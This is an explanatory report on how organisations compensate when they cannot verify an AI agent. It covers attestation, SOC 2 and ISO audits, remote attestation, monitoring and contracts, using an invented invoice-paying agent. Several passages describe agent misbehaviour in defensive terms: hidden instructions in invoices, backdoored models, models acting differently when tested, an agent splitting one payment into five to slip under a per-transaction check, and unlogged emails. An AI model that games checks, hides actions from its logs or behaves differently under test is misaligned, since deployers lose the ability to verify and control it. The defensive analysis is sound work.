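# Compensating controls for AI agents that cannot be verified: attestation, external audit access, behavioural monitoring and contractual commitment

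## Why some AI agents cannot be verified, and the four controls used instead

Compensating controls for AI agents are the measures an organisation uses when it must rely on an agent but cannot check the provider's claims about it. Such agents already pay bills, answer customers and change records in company databases. The *provider* is the company that builds or operates the agent, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to work and has to decide whether to rely on it. Deployers mostly use one or more of four measures: attestation, external audit access, behavioural monitoring and contractual commitment.

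A hypothetical manufacturer receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month and uses an AI agent rented from a provider to pay them. Under the manufacturer's rules, nobody may pay more than $10,000 on an invoice without a named manager's approval. The provider claims that the agent follows this rule. What would it take to verify that claim?

### What an AI agent is, and what checking one would take

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. A system without this loop, such as a chatbot that answers one question and stops, is not an agent under the paper's definition. In one turn of the loop, the invoice agent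 might open an email, read the attached invoice, find the matching purchase order and draft a payment.

The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers (its *weights*) that takes in text and produces more text. The *harness* is the software that runs the model, calls its tools, feeds the results back and usually writes the log. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and call the rest a scaffold, but here it covers both because a deployer rarely sees them separately. Tools are the programs the agent can call, in this case the accounting system and the bank's payment interface. Permissions determine which accounts the agent can reach through those tools and which actions it can take. Memory is whatever the harness keeps from one task to the next, such as a note that a supplier has changed its bank details. The provider also writes a system prompt,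 which gives the model standing instructions in ordinary language before each task. All of this configuration can change while the weights stay the same. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) locates most of the security weaknesses in this configuration, since an attacker can steal the agent's credentials or slip an instruction into its prompt without touching the model.

If the $10,000 rule were a line in an ordinary payment program, an auditor could find it, trace every path that leads to a payment, and conclude that no invoice can bypass it. In an agent, the rule may be only a sentence in the system prompt, which models usually but not always follow. To verify the provider's claim, the manufacturer would have to know which model, prompt, harness, tools and permissions make up the agent. It would need grounds for thinking that this combination will follow the rule on every invoice,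 including unusual and hostile ones. It would also need to know that the combination in use next March is the one that was examined.

An agent is *opaque* if the deployer cannot inspect its inner workings, configuration or test evidence well enough to check a claim about it. The *evidence gap* is the difference between the evidence needed to check the claim and the evidence the deployer can obtain.

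By this definition, an agent is opaque with respect to some claims and not others. If the manufacturer's bank refuses any single transfer above $10,000 from the agent's account, the manufacturer can confirm that with the bank, even though the model is secret. But it cannot confirm with the bank that the agent will never pay a $50,000 invoice in five parts. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, a post from the research and advisory firm Forrester, describes the same problem with smaller sums. Company policy caps each transaction at $1,000, and the agent responds to a request for $5,000 by making five transfers, each of which passes the check.

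### Why the check fails

The most obvious obstacle to verification is secrecy. According to Forrester, a firm that runs third-party agents does not control their code, prompts, tests or reasoning architecture. It receives limits on what the agent can do and claims about how it behaves, but no evidence of how that behaviour comes about. Some agents do not even expose their plans. Many providers cannot inspect the underlying model either, because they rent it from another company.

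Secrecy would matter less if the agent stayed the same, because a good test result would then stay useful. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how quickly a result can go out of date. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third model from the access route Facchini had used. The fourth was still sold under the same name, but the extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. A shift like that might be harmless in an invoice agent. A deployer should be more concerned about how much warning it can expect. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes in documents that they can edit, and in both cases where Facchini could check a notice period,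 the provider had not kept to it.

An agent can change even when its underlying model does not. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that a provider can alter the system prompt, safety filters, tools and routing of requests between models while keeping the same model name. The weights can also change under a constant name. DeepSeek's *deepseek-chat*, for example, went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5, conducted twice under the same name, two months apart, which found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

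Even if the provider froze everything and let the manufacturer test as much as it liked, the tests would cover only the inputs somebody thought of. If the agent handles 1,000 test invoices without a breach, and those invoices are a random sample of the kind that will arrive, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 0.3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). At 2,000 invoices a month, that still allows up to about six breaches a month. The sample is also unlikely to be truly random, because a fraudulent supplier may hide an instruction to the agent in the small print of a PDF, which past invoices may not contain. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's website, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the general finding that current tests often fail to anticipate performance in real use. Some models can also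 tell a test from real use and behave differently in it, according to the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

The extreme case is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays hidden until one particular input triggers it. Ordinary testing reveals a backdoor only if someone supplies that input. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *Weight Oracles* that methods which monitor a model's internal activity have the same weakness. The paper cites earlier work that used cryptography to build backdoors that no feasible search would trigger.

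Kabra and colleagues tried to predict how a network behaves from its weights alone, without running it. They trained a language model of three billion parameters to answer questions about other networks' weights, then tested it on 100 networks, half of which had backdoors of a kind absent from its training. For the simplest kind of backdoor, it ranked a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one about 93% of the time. Across four kinds, including some built to evade detection, the figure was 81%. The setting that caught 94% of the simplest backdoors also wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean networks. This is real progress, but the tested networks had only about 2,000 parameters. Kabra and colleagues call scaling to realistic sizes the main open challenge, and expect the direct approach to become impractical beyond a few million parameters.

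Newer models have done better, but the limit remains. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes earlier work in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read small networks from their raw weights alone. Editing larger language models in the same work required code and repeated evaluation, which is again a form of testing. Looking inside a running model also has limits. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets and found that internal structure helped to predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar strings. But the effect of switching off a component when a model processed familiar data was only weakly related to the effect on unfamiliar data. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes a logical limit on probes, which read a model's internal state and give an output. If a probe gives different outputs for two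 situations, the model represents them differently, but identical outputs do not show that it represents them the same way unless the probe loses no information about the state it reads. An inspector's failure to find a hidden distinction therefore does not prove that the model lacks one.

Removing one of these obstacles does not remove the others. For example, a manufacturer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines avoids the problems of secrecy and silent updates. But it still cannot test the model on every possible invoice, or predict from the weights how the model will handle next year's payments.

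### How much providers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of what deployers can see from outside. It surveys 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025 and is the current edition, according to the project's site. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The survey found no information on external testing for 23 agents and documents such testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. At the product level, 23 agents were fully closed source.

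Of the 240 safety fields, eight for each agent, 135 were empty. Agents that businesses use to automate their workflows, which would include an invoice agent, had the highest share of empty fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents. Even a filled field can contain little detail. HubSpot's Breeze agents went through an outside penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

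Only four agents had their own safety document; for the others, any evidence described the underlying model. Staufer criticises this in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, saying that many developers focus on the language model and disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it. Evidence about the model may not apply to the agent, because a model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently when it has a harness, a memory and access to a bank account.

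Staufer and colleagues read public material and ran no tests of their own, so an empty field means that they found no publication. A provider may still have run tests that it shows only to paying customers. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Even when a published safety test is thorough, a deployer still needs to confirm that the agent in service is the version that was tested. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether this was possible at nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published safety figures, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and not for every figure. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the version on sale was the one in the safety report. Six had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Only one person did the scoring, though a co-author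 checked the evidence afterwards, so the finer distinctions may not be reliable. The finding that no company offered a way to confirm the version is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples. Such confirmation is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployed version with a code computed from its contents, so a tester who records the code can later confirm that nothing has changed.

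### The four controls

A compensating control is a substitute measure that someone accepts, with recorded reasons, when the required one cannot be carried out. Auditors and security specialists used the term long before AI agents existed. If an office is too small to have one clerk enter payments and another approve them, an auditor may instead accept the owner reading the bank statement every month. The payment card industry's security standard also allows a business that cannot meet a requirement as written to meet it another way, under certain conditions.

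*Attestation* is a signed statement that something is true. A person or firm can sign it, as when a provider's security chief certifies which model version is in use. Hardware can also produce it, as when a chip signs a report of the software loaded on a remote machine. The signature distinguishes attestation from the documents providers already publish. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the usual document describing a model, offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description.

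*External audit access* is what an outside examiner is allowed to see, run, ask and publish. It ranges from sending questions to the finished agent, as any customer could, to reading its prompts and weights on the provider's premises. The examiner inspects what the deployer has neither the right nor the skill to inspect.

*Behavioural monitoring* means recording and examining what the agent does in use. For the manufacturer, this could mean comparing payments with approvals every day. It doesn't require access to the model, but the record must be trustworthy.

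*Contractual commitment* is a legally binding promise by the provider, with a remedy if the provider breaks it. The provider might promise to give 60 days' notice before changing the model, or to repay any money the agent pays out against the rule.

### Adding evidence and reducing harm

Some of these controls add evidence that a claim is true, some reduce the harm if it is false, and some do both. Deployers easily mistake one function for the other.

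The manufacturer's expected loss in a year is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability, in its judgement, that the claim about the $10,000 rule is false, and *L* is what it would lose in that year if the claim is false. If *p* is 10% and *L* is $400,000, the expected loss is $40,000. Suppose an outside examiner tests the agent and finds no breach, and the manufacturer lowers *p* to 4%. The expected loss falls to $16,000, but *L* stays the same. Suppose instead that the manufacturer doesn't hire the examiner but gets the provider to promise to repay up to $300,000. *p* stays at 10%, but if the provider can pay and does, *L* falls to $100,000 and the expected loss to $10,000.

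The promise would be the better buy if only money mattered, but it has hardly changed *p*. It gives the finance director almost nothing to tell the manufacturer's own auditors when they ask whether the agent keeps the rule. The examiner might also have found a breach, which would have raised *p* sharply before any money left the account. Repayment reduces only the manufacturer's loss. If the agent had leaked suppliers' personal data instead of overpaying an invoice, repaying the manufacturer would have done little for the suppliers.

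Attestation and external audit access affect *p* almost entirely. Contractual commitment mainly affects *L*, with some effect on *p* if a provider that expected breaches would have refused to sign. Behavioural monitoring can affect both. A weekly review limits the loss from a fault to a week's wrong payments instead of a year's, and a long clean record is some evidence that the agent keeps the rule.

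Many of the measures deployers already have limit the harm an agent can do. Forrester surveys products that withhold a credential or block a tool, and notes that they do not change the agent's reasoning. One product ties every payment to an invoice number and allows only one payment process per number, which blocks the five-transfer trick even if nobody understands the agent's plan. Such a lock might be more useful to the manufacturer than any of the four controls. It replaces the claim "the agent does not split payments" with "the payment system rejects split payments", which can be checked by reading ordinary code. The lock adds evidence about the agent only if someone reads the lock's log. A rejected second payment shows that the agent tried to split an invoice, and the manufacturer may then wonder what else the agent does where no lock exists.

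## Stating the missing evidence before choosing a control

A deployer should choose a control according to the evidence it lacks. If the manufacturer is worried that the agent splits invoices, even a valid signed certificate of the model version will not help. To identify what it lacks, the deployer must first write down the claim it relies on and name the evidence that would settle it. It should then record which part of that evidence it cannot get, and why. It needs this record before it can say what a substitute would have to achieve.

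### Writing a claim that records can settle

Providers often describe their agents too vaguely for anyone to check what they say. For example, "A person approves every external email" does not specify which approvals count, which months it covers or which records would confirm it. The chapter *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) calls a claim *auditable* when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records must be obtainable, and the claim must name who writes each of them. "Our agent is safe" can be rejected without checking any logs because it specifies none of these things.

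The definition adapts a step from professional assurance work, in which a practitioner checks a statement against agreed criteria. Before accepting the job, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. Fixing the decision rule in advance also prevents either side from choosing a convenient rule after seeing the records.

A record is only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can alter it. A log kept by the harness and a bank statement may list the same payments, but the provider controls only the log. Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it.

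Auditors can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every such action and that each one conformed. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from an overlapping group, judged single actions in a similar way. Supporting a claim about a whole month of actions also requires evidence that none are missing from the records, which is much harder to provide.

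### One claim and five sets of records

Zhao applies the method to an imaginary firm whose agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them out. The chapter's records are invented for teaching, and nobody ran an agent. The case shows how the reasoning works, but it does not measure how often real claims fail or how well auditors would apply the method.

The firm's original statement is that a person approves every external email. The rewritten statement covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must comply with version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a *grant*, a permission issued by a separate authorisation server. The grant specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. The agent, the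 authorisation server and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, each write one of the three records.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It does not cover emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer who had read only the original might have expected more.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows email to any address. The configuration shows what the agent could do but does not record emails, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

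In State B, the auditor has all three records for one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and hash, so this email met the policy. To support the claim about March, the auditor still needs matching records for every other delivery.

State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed the email in the chat window, and the gateway shows that it went out, but the server's log contains no grant. If the server's log is complete for that period, it contradicts the claim. The confirmation shows only that someone using that account clicked in the agent's own interface, not what they understood. The verdict does not settle who is legally responsible.

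In State D, the agent's log entry for another email lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the auditor cannot reach a verdict on this email. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

In State E, each entry in the agent's signed log includes a hash of the previous entry, so later tampering should be detectable. The signatures verify, but the log lists three emails and the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email's origin can't be determined without another record, such as one identifying the program that sent it.

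### Why one exception is enough to refute a claim

The press email alone refutes the claim about March, but no number of emails like the one in State B would establish it. Zhao proves this under a simple model in which the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its own records but never invents any. Zhao also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter those records.

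Suppose the agent sends three emails, has grants for only the first two, and omits the third from its log. The log is identical to the one it would have produced if it had sent only the first two, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. The only verdict that is correct in both is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not.

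The same argument applies whenever a violating action could have occurred without changing any independent record. Signing the log does not help, because leaving an action out of the log does not change the signed entries. Experiments on logs written by the harness support this. The argument applies to approvals too. If only the agent records that a person approved a payment, its record would look the same if nobody had approved it.

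Refuting the claim takes much less evidence, but a suspicious entry alone is not enough. The auditor needs one authenticated action and a complete record of approvals that includes no approval for that action. State D lacked a complete record, so an apparently similar email led to a different verdict.

These conditions are necessary for support, but Zhao does not claim that they are sufficient. A gateway gives full coverage only if no action can bypass it. The model's assumption that independent writers are accurate is also optimistic, since a mail gateway can drop entries like any other system.

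A deployer might object that hardly any claim containing the word "every" can meet this standard. Zhao leaves aside sampling and materiality, which financial auditors use to allow for small errors, but the deployer can apply them by writing a tolerance into the claim. For example, if a random sample of about 3,000 payments contains no violations, the deployer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand payments broke the policy. The sample must come from a complete list of payments, so the deployer still needs the independent record. A tolerance suits small, scattered errors better than fraud, where a single payment may account for most of the loss.

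### Five kinds of claim

The evidence a claim needs depends on what the claim is about. Most claims about agents concern the system's identity, its past conduct, its future conduct, the provider's practices, or who bears the loss.

An identity claim is about which system is running, for example "the agent in service is the one we tested". To verify it, Zhao would compare the identifiers recorded during a run with those of the documented model, tool descriptions and controls, including any approval step. A matching model name is not enough, because providers can change what the name refers to.

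The email case is about past conduct. An auditor can settle such a claim completely from records if someone other than the audited party wrote enough of them and the policy can be checked from records alone. For example, an auditor can check that every payment went to an account on the list by comparing account numbers, but checking that the agent paid only for goods of acceptable quality requires a judgement that no log field contains.

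The deployer usually cares most about the agent's future conduct, and no record of that exists yet. The deployer has to infer it from past conduct and tests, with some reason to think that the agent and its inputs will stay similar. Zhao gives a measured example of how weak that inference can be. A tool for spotting agents with more privileges than they need scored 0.654 on 1,187 configurations from six sources, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. A rule that flagged every configuration scored 0.601. The tool's score ranged from 0.411 on one source to 0.961 on another, and on two sources it did slightly worse than flagging everything. The overall score alone would therefore tell a buyer little about how the tool would perform on the buyer's own agents.

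Claims about the provider's practices include "we test every release against hidden instructions" and "we delete invoices after 30 days". Records that could confirm or contradict these claims usually exist, but the provider writes and keeps nearly all of them. The deployer can seldom tell whether the claims are true unless the provider lets an outsider examine the evidence.

The contract, the law and the provider's ability to pay determine who bears the loss. A provider can truthfully say "We will refund any wrong payment" even if its agent is very bad. A deployer can usually check more of this claim than of the others, because it has a copy of the contract.

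Salespeople often combine several kinds of claim in one sentence. "Our independently tested agent has never mispaid a supplier, and you are covered if it does" contains a claim about practices, a claim about the past and a claim about loss. The buyer probably wants to know that the agent will not mispay next year, which the salesperson has not promised.

### What a substitute has to achieve

Once the deployer knows which evidence is missing, it needs a test for proposed substitutes. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) provides a detailed one. The standard protects card data, so it does not govern an agent that pays suppliers by bank transfer, but its criteria work well there too.

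A business may use a compensating control only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. The control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, go "above and beyond" the other requirements, and address any additional risk created by not meeting the requirement as written. It must also work now and in future, so a business cannot use one to make up for a task it missed two quarters ago.

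The "above and beyond" test prevents a business from counting the same measure twice. For example, a business that cannot encrypt administrators' passwords as they cross the network may not offer its password complexity rules as compensation, because the standard already requires them for those passwords and they do not stop someone reading a password in transit. A measure may count if the standard requires it in other areas but not for the item in question, and a business may combine existing measures with new ones.

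Requiring a constraint separates businesses that cannot comply from those that would rather not. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, the council's Lauren Holloway gives the typical case as an old system that nobody can update. Businesses that choose to meet a requirement's objective in their own way must use the customised approach instead, with its own risk analysis and test evidence. By this distinction, a deployer cannot claim a constraint if it rents an opaque agent because it is cheaper, when an inspectable one would do the job. Similarly, under the council's *AI Principles*, an AI system that is hard to understand must still meet every requirement that applies to it.

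The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) does not approve individual compensating controls because it is not on site and cannot see the whole environment. Instead, a trained assessor decides whether a control is sufficient. Under the council's June 2026 guidance, an assessor who helped design a control may not assess it. An equivalent rule for agents would stop a provider that sells the monitoring from also certifying that it is good enough.

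The standard's worksheet has six rows: the constraint, the definition of the compensating control, the objectives of the original and substitute controls, the additional risk, how the business validated the control, and how it will maintain it. In *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, NIST likewise expects a sound rationale and a written, risk-based justification, and expects responsible officials to approve any decision to leave a control out. Singapore's financial regulator has proposed something close to a compensating control for AI. Its proposed guidelines call for "compensatory testing" when a vendor discloses too little, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*.

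"Similar defence" is the hardest requirement for opaque agents to meet. The standard gives the example of a network interface with a known flaw that the vendor has not yet fixed. The business isolates that part of the network, restricts the interface to the few devices that need it, and monitors all traffic to it. Because the flaw's location is known, an assessor can follow an attacker's route and see where each measure would block or reveal the attack.

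Nobody knows which invoice will make an opaque agent misbehave, or whether one exists. The original check would have shown, before any money moved, that no invoice could lead to a forbidden payment. None of the four controls can show this. An attestation can identify the software, but it doesn't show how the software will treat an unfamiliar invoice. Outside examiners test only a sample, behavioural monitoring often detects a payment after it has left, and a contractual commitment pays out even later.

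The exception is a barrier outside the agent, like the payment lock described earlier. For the one claim it covers, such a barrier can be as good as inspecting the agent. Without one, the four controls usually close only part of the gap. The deployer should then record what remains uncovered and have a named person accept it, because it would be false to mark the requirement as met.

### The invoice-payment case

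An invented wholesaler, larger than the manufacturer, rents a closed agent that makes 20,000 supplier payments a month. It pays the provider €240,000 a year, or €1 per payment. The provider claims that the agent never pays an unapproved payee, even when an invoice contains text telling it to. If the claim is false, the wholesaler expects to lose €2 million a year, which is *L* in the earlier formula. The wholesaler has not yet settled on a figure for *p*, the probability that the claim is false, and the final calculation will depend on how much each control changes *p*.

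The first difficulty is defining "payee". A fraudster can send an invoice in an approved supplier's name but list a different bank account, and an agent that checks only names would pay it. The wholesaler therefore defines an approved payee as a bank account on its supplier list. Two named employees maintain the list, and the agent can read it but not change it. This fits the council's *AI Principles*, which advise against letting AI systems give management-level approvals.

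The wholesaler also gives the agent a bank account that no employee uses, to avoid the doubt about the sender that arose in State E. Finally, it asks the bank to refuse payments to accounts not on the list, but in this invented case the bank does not offer that service.

The worksheet below takes its first rows from Zhao's method and the rest from the payment-card standard. All the entries are invented.

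| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | The agent never pays an unapproved payee, even when an invoice tells it to. |
| Kind of claim | Past conduct for each completed month; future conduct for the rest of the contract year. |
| Policy | Payee policy, version 1: every payment goes to a bank account that was on the supplier list when the payment left. |
| Actions and period | Every payment from the agent's bank account, checked month by month for 12 months. |
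| Records and writers | Bank statement (the bank); supplier list with its history of changes (the purchasing database); invoices as received (the wholesaler's mail server); agent log (the provider's harness). |
| Decision rule for each month | Contradicted by one payment to an account off the list, if the list's history is complete. Supported if every payment on a complete bank statement matches the list. Otherwise undecidable. |
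| Evidence missing | How the agent treats hostile invoices it has not yet met; whether the version in use is the one tested; the provider's own test results. |
| Constraint | The provider keeps the model, prompt and harness secret. Even with full access, no known method could check every possible invoice. The bank cannot restrict payments to a list. |
| Objective of the original check | To show, before money leaves, that no invoice can lead to a payment off the list. |
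| Additional risk | A hidden instruction that works once may work again on many invoices before anyone notices. |
| Compensating controls | Not yet chosen. Each must name the missing evidence it supplies or the loss it limits. |
| Validation | Someone other than the provider plants hostile invoices and false entries, and records how many the controls catch. |
| Maintenance | Repeat the validation after every known change to the agent, and at least once a year. |

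The wholesaler can settle its claim about a completed month without the provider's help, because the records it needs come from the bank and the purchasing database, neither of which the provider controls. The wholesaler only has to compare 20,000 account numbers with the list as it stood on the day of each payment. A match would settle the claim as written, but it would not prove that every payment was proper, because an employee may have been tricked into adding a fraudster's account to the list.

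The wholesaler learns much less about the words "even when an invoice contains text telling the agent to pay one". A clean month provides no evidence for that part of the claim if no such invoice arrived. Suppose four arrived and the agent resisted them all. If later attacks resemble those four, the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 hostile invoices without a failure. The wholesaler is unlikely to receive that many in normal business, and it may not recognise the ones it does receive, because the attackers will have tried to hide the text.

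The "above and beyond" test also rules out the monthly comparison of the bank statement with the ledger. The wholesaler's accountants have made this comparison since before the agent arrived, and the wholesaler still decided that it needed more evidence, so the comparison cannot compensate for the missing evidence. A daily comparison with the supplier list would be a new measure, and it could catch a wrong payment up to a month earlier.

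## Attestation: signed statements and hardware reports

The wholesaler can check each finished month itself, but it relies on the provider for two entries on its worksheet: whether the agent in service is the version that was tested, and what the test results were. Providers usually supply both through a signed attestation.

A salesperson who calls an agent "attested" may mean that an accountant signed an opinion or that a chip signed a report of which software was loaded. The buyer has to ask which is meant and what the signature covers.

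### The provider's own declaration

The simplest attestation is a signed letter from the provider. Its head of security might write that the invoice agent runs model version 4.2 and ignores instructions hidden in invoices. The provider itself chose the criteria and did the testing, if there was any. The letter is still worth asking for if it is specific, because it commits a named officer to a version number that other evidence could later contradict.

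A digital signature doesn't make such a declaration more honest. *AEX* (2026) proposes signing the responses that customers' programs receive from a model's interface (API). The signature ties each response to the request that produced it, so a customer can detect a middleman who rewrote the request or cut off the response. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that they signed the response. The paper does not claim that the design reveals hidden prompts or retrieval, or proves which weights produced the response.

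### Accountants' reports

In the United States, the usual accountant's report on a provider's controls is SOC 2, short for System and Organization Controls. The provider's management describes its system and asserts that its controls meet certain criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines the assertion and signs an opinion. The criteria come from the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and fall into the five categories that Deloitte lists: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The provider decides which categories to include.

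In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, and the accountant also tests whether the controls worked during it. A Type 1 report can therefore be accurate even if staff stopped following a control the next day.

The title page of a SOC 2 report shows a buyer which categories and period the examination covered. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024), from a seller of AI-based contract management software, covers security, availability and confidentiality for the twelve months to 30 September 2024. It does not list processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation, so a customer would need other evidence that the software reads contracts correctly. ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025),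 from a travel company, covers only security and availability, and only from December 2024 to February 2025. Neither company did anything wrong, but a wholesaler that accepted a similar report as evidence about payments would be relying on an examination that did not cover them.

The most useful part of a Type 2 report is near the end, where it lists each control, the accountant's test and the result. An *exception* is a case in which the control failed the test. The accountant can still give a clean opinion if other controls made up for the failure, so a buyer who reads only the opinion may miss an exception that matters to them. Even a result with no exceptions has limits. Suppose the provider requires a second engineer to approve every change to the system prompt, and the accountant draws 25 changes at random from a large number and finds that all were approved. At 95% confidence, as many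 as 11% of all the changes could still have lacked approval, and the approved prompts may still work badly.

Two other passages can narrow what a report covers. One lists controls that the report assumes the customer operates, such as removing former employees' accounts. The other lists the provider's own suppliers and whether the accountant examined them. If the provider rents its model from another company and leaves that company out, the report does not cover the part of the agent that reads the invoices. KPMG also reminds customers that managers who hand a task to a service company remain accountable for it to their board, regulators and customers. They need their own controls over what passes between the two firms.

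Elsewhere, accountants often work under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) from the IAASB, which sets international standards for auditors. The standard covers assurance on anything except historical financial information. It does not prescribe one set of criteria, so an accountant could use it to report on a claim as narrow as "every payment in March went to an account on the supplier list". An accountant should decline to report on "our agent is safe", because the information must be verifiable and the criteria suitable, as the accounting firm MHA explains.

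An ISAE 3000 report can give *reasonable* or *limited* assurance, and readers should check which, because the two conclusions can look alike to someone skimming the last page. IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements* notes that with reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a material misstatement to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively. With limited assurance, the accountant does less work and says only that nothing came to light to suggest the statement is wrong.

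Few accountants can test a language model themselves, so they will probably hire an expert who can. The IAASB (2026) has amended the standard to reflect new ethical rules on using outside experts. The amendments apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. A buyer should find out who the expert was and what the expert did, because the accountant's signature may depend on that work.

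### Management-system certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews a company uses to run its AI work. A certification body signs the certificate. Its auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records, usually in a full first audit, shorter annual visits and a renewal audit after three years.

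They check that the company has a procedure for assessing the risks of its AI systems and follows it, but not that a particular agent refuses hostile invoices. The standard sets no minimum score for agents. A company could hold a valid certificate, record in its risk assessment that the agent sometimes obeys hidden instructions, and accept the risk on its customers' behalf.

The certificate is usually a page or two long. Its scope statement names the activities and sites covered, and a buyer should check that they include the product it is renting. A separate document, the Statement of Applicability, lists which of the standard's suggested controls the company adopted and why it left out the others. Auditors record shortcomings in a report to the company, not on the certificate, and the company can be certified with minor ones still open if it has a plan to fix them. A buyer has to ask for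 the Statement of Applicability and the auditors' report. Bank supervisors also limit how far a firm may rely on such certificates.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation can show the wholesaler, within limits, what is currently running on the provider's machine, which no accountant or certification body can do. Most designs follow an architecture that Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out in *RFC 9334*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

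The architecture separates three roles. The *attester* is the machine that runs the agent, the *verifier* checks the machine's report, and the *relying party* acts on the result. The wholesaler would be the relying party and might also run the verifier.

1. The verifier sends the machine a *nonce*, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The machine collects its *measurements*, which are hashes of the software it loaded. It took them in layers as it started. Code fixed in the hardware measured the next program before running it, that program measured the one after it, and so on. If the designers extended the chain far enough, it also includes the model's weights, the system prompt and the tool definitions.
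3. The hardware signs the measurements and the nonce with a key that only it holds.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the help of a certificate from the manufacturer, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes of the approved software.
5. The relying party decides what to do. The wholesaler might send the day's invoices only after a match.

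The last step is a decision. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. A match gives the wholesaler a reason to send the invoices, but the wholesaler sets the policy.

The nonce prevents the provider from replaying an old report. It shows that the hardware signed after the challenge arrived, but the measurements may date from when the machine started, perhaps weeks earlier. The machine's state can also change immediately after the signature. A deployer should therefore ask how often the verifier sends a challenge, and whether the provider can replace a prompt or tool without restarting the measured software.

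Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), so a report on the main processor alone would not cover the hardware that does most of the computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that covers both. The verifier receives one signed report from the Intel processor and another from the Nvidia GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the whole chain passes verification. The hardware also encrypts the weights and prompts in memory, so the company that hosts the machine cannot read them.

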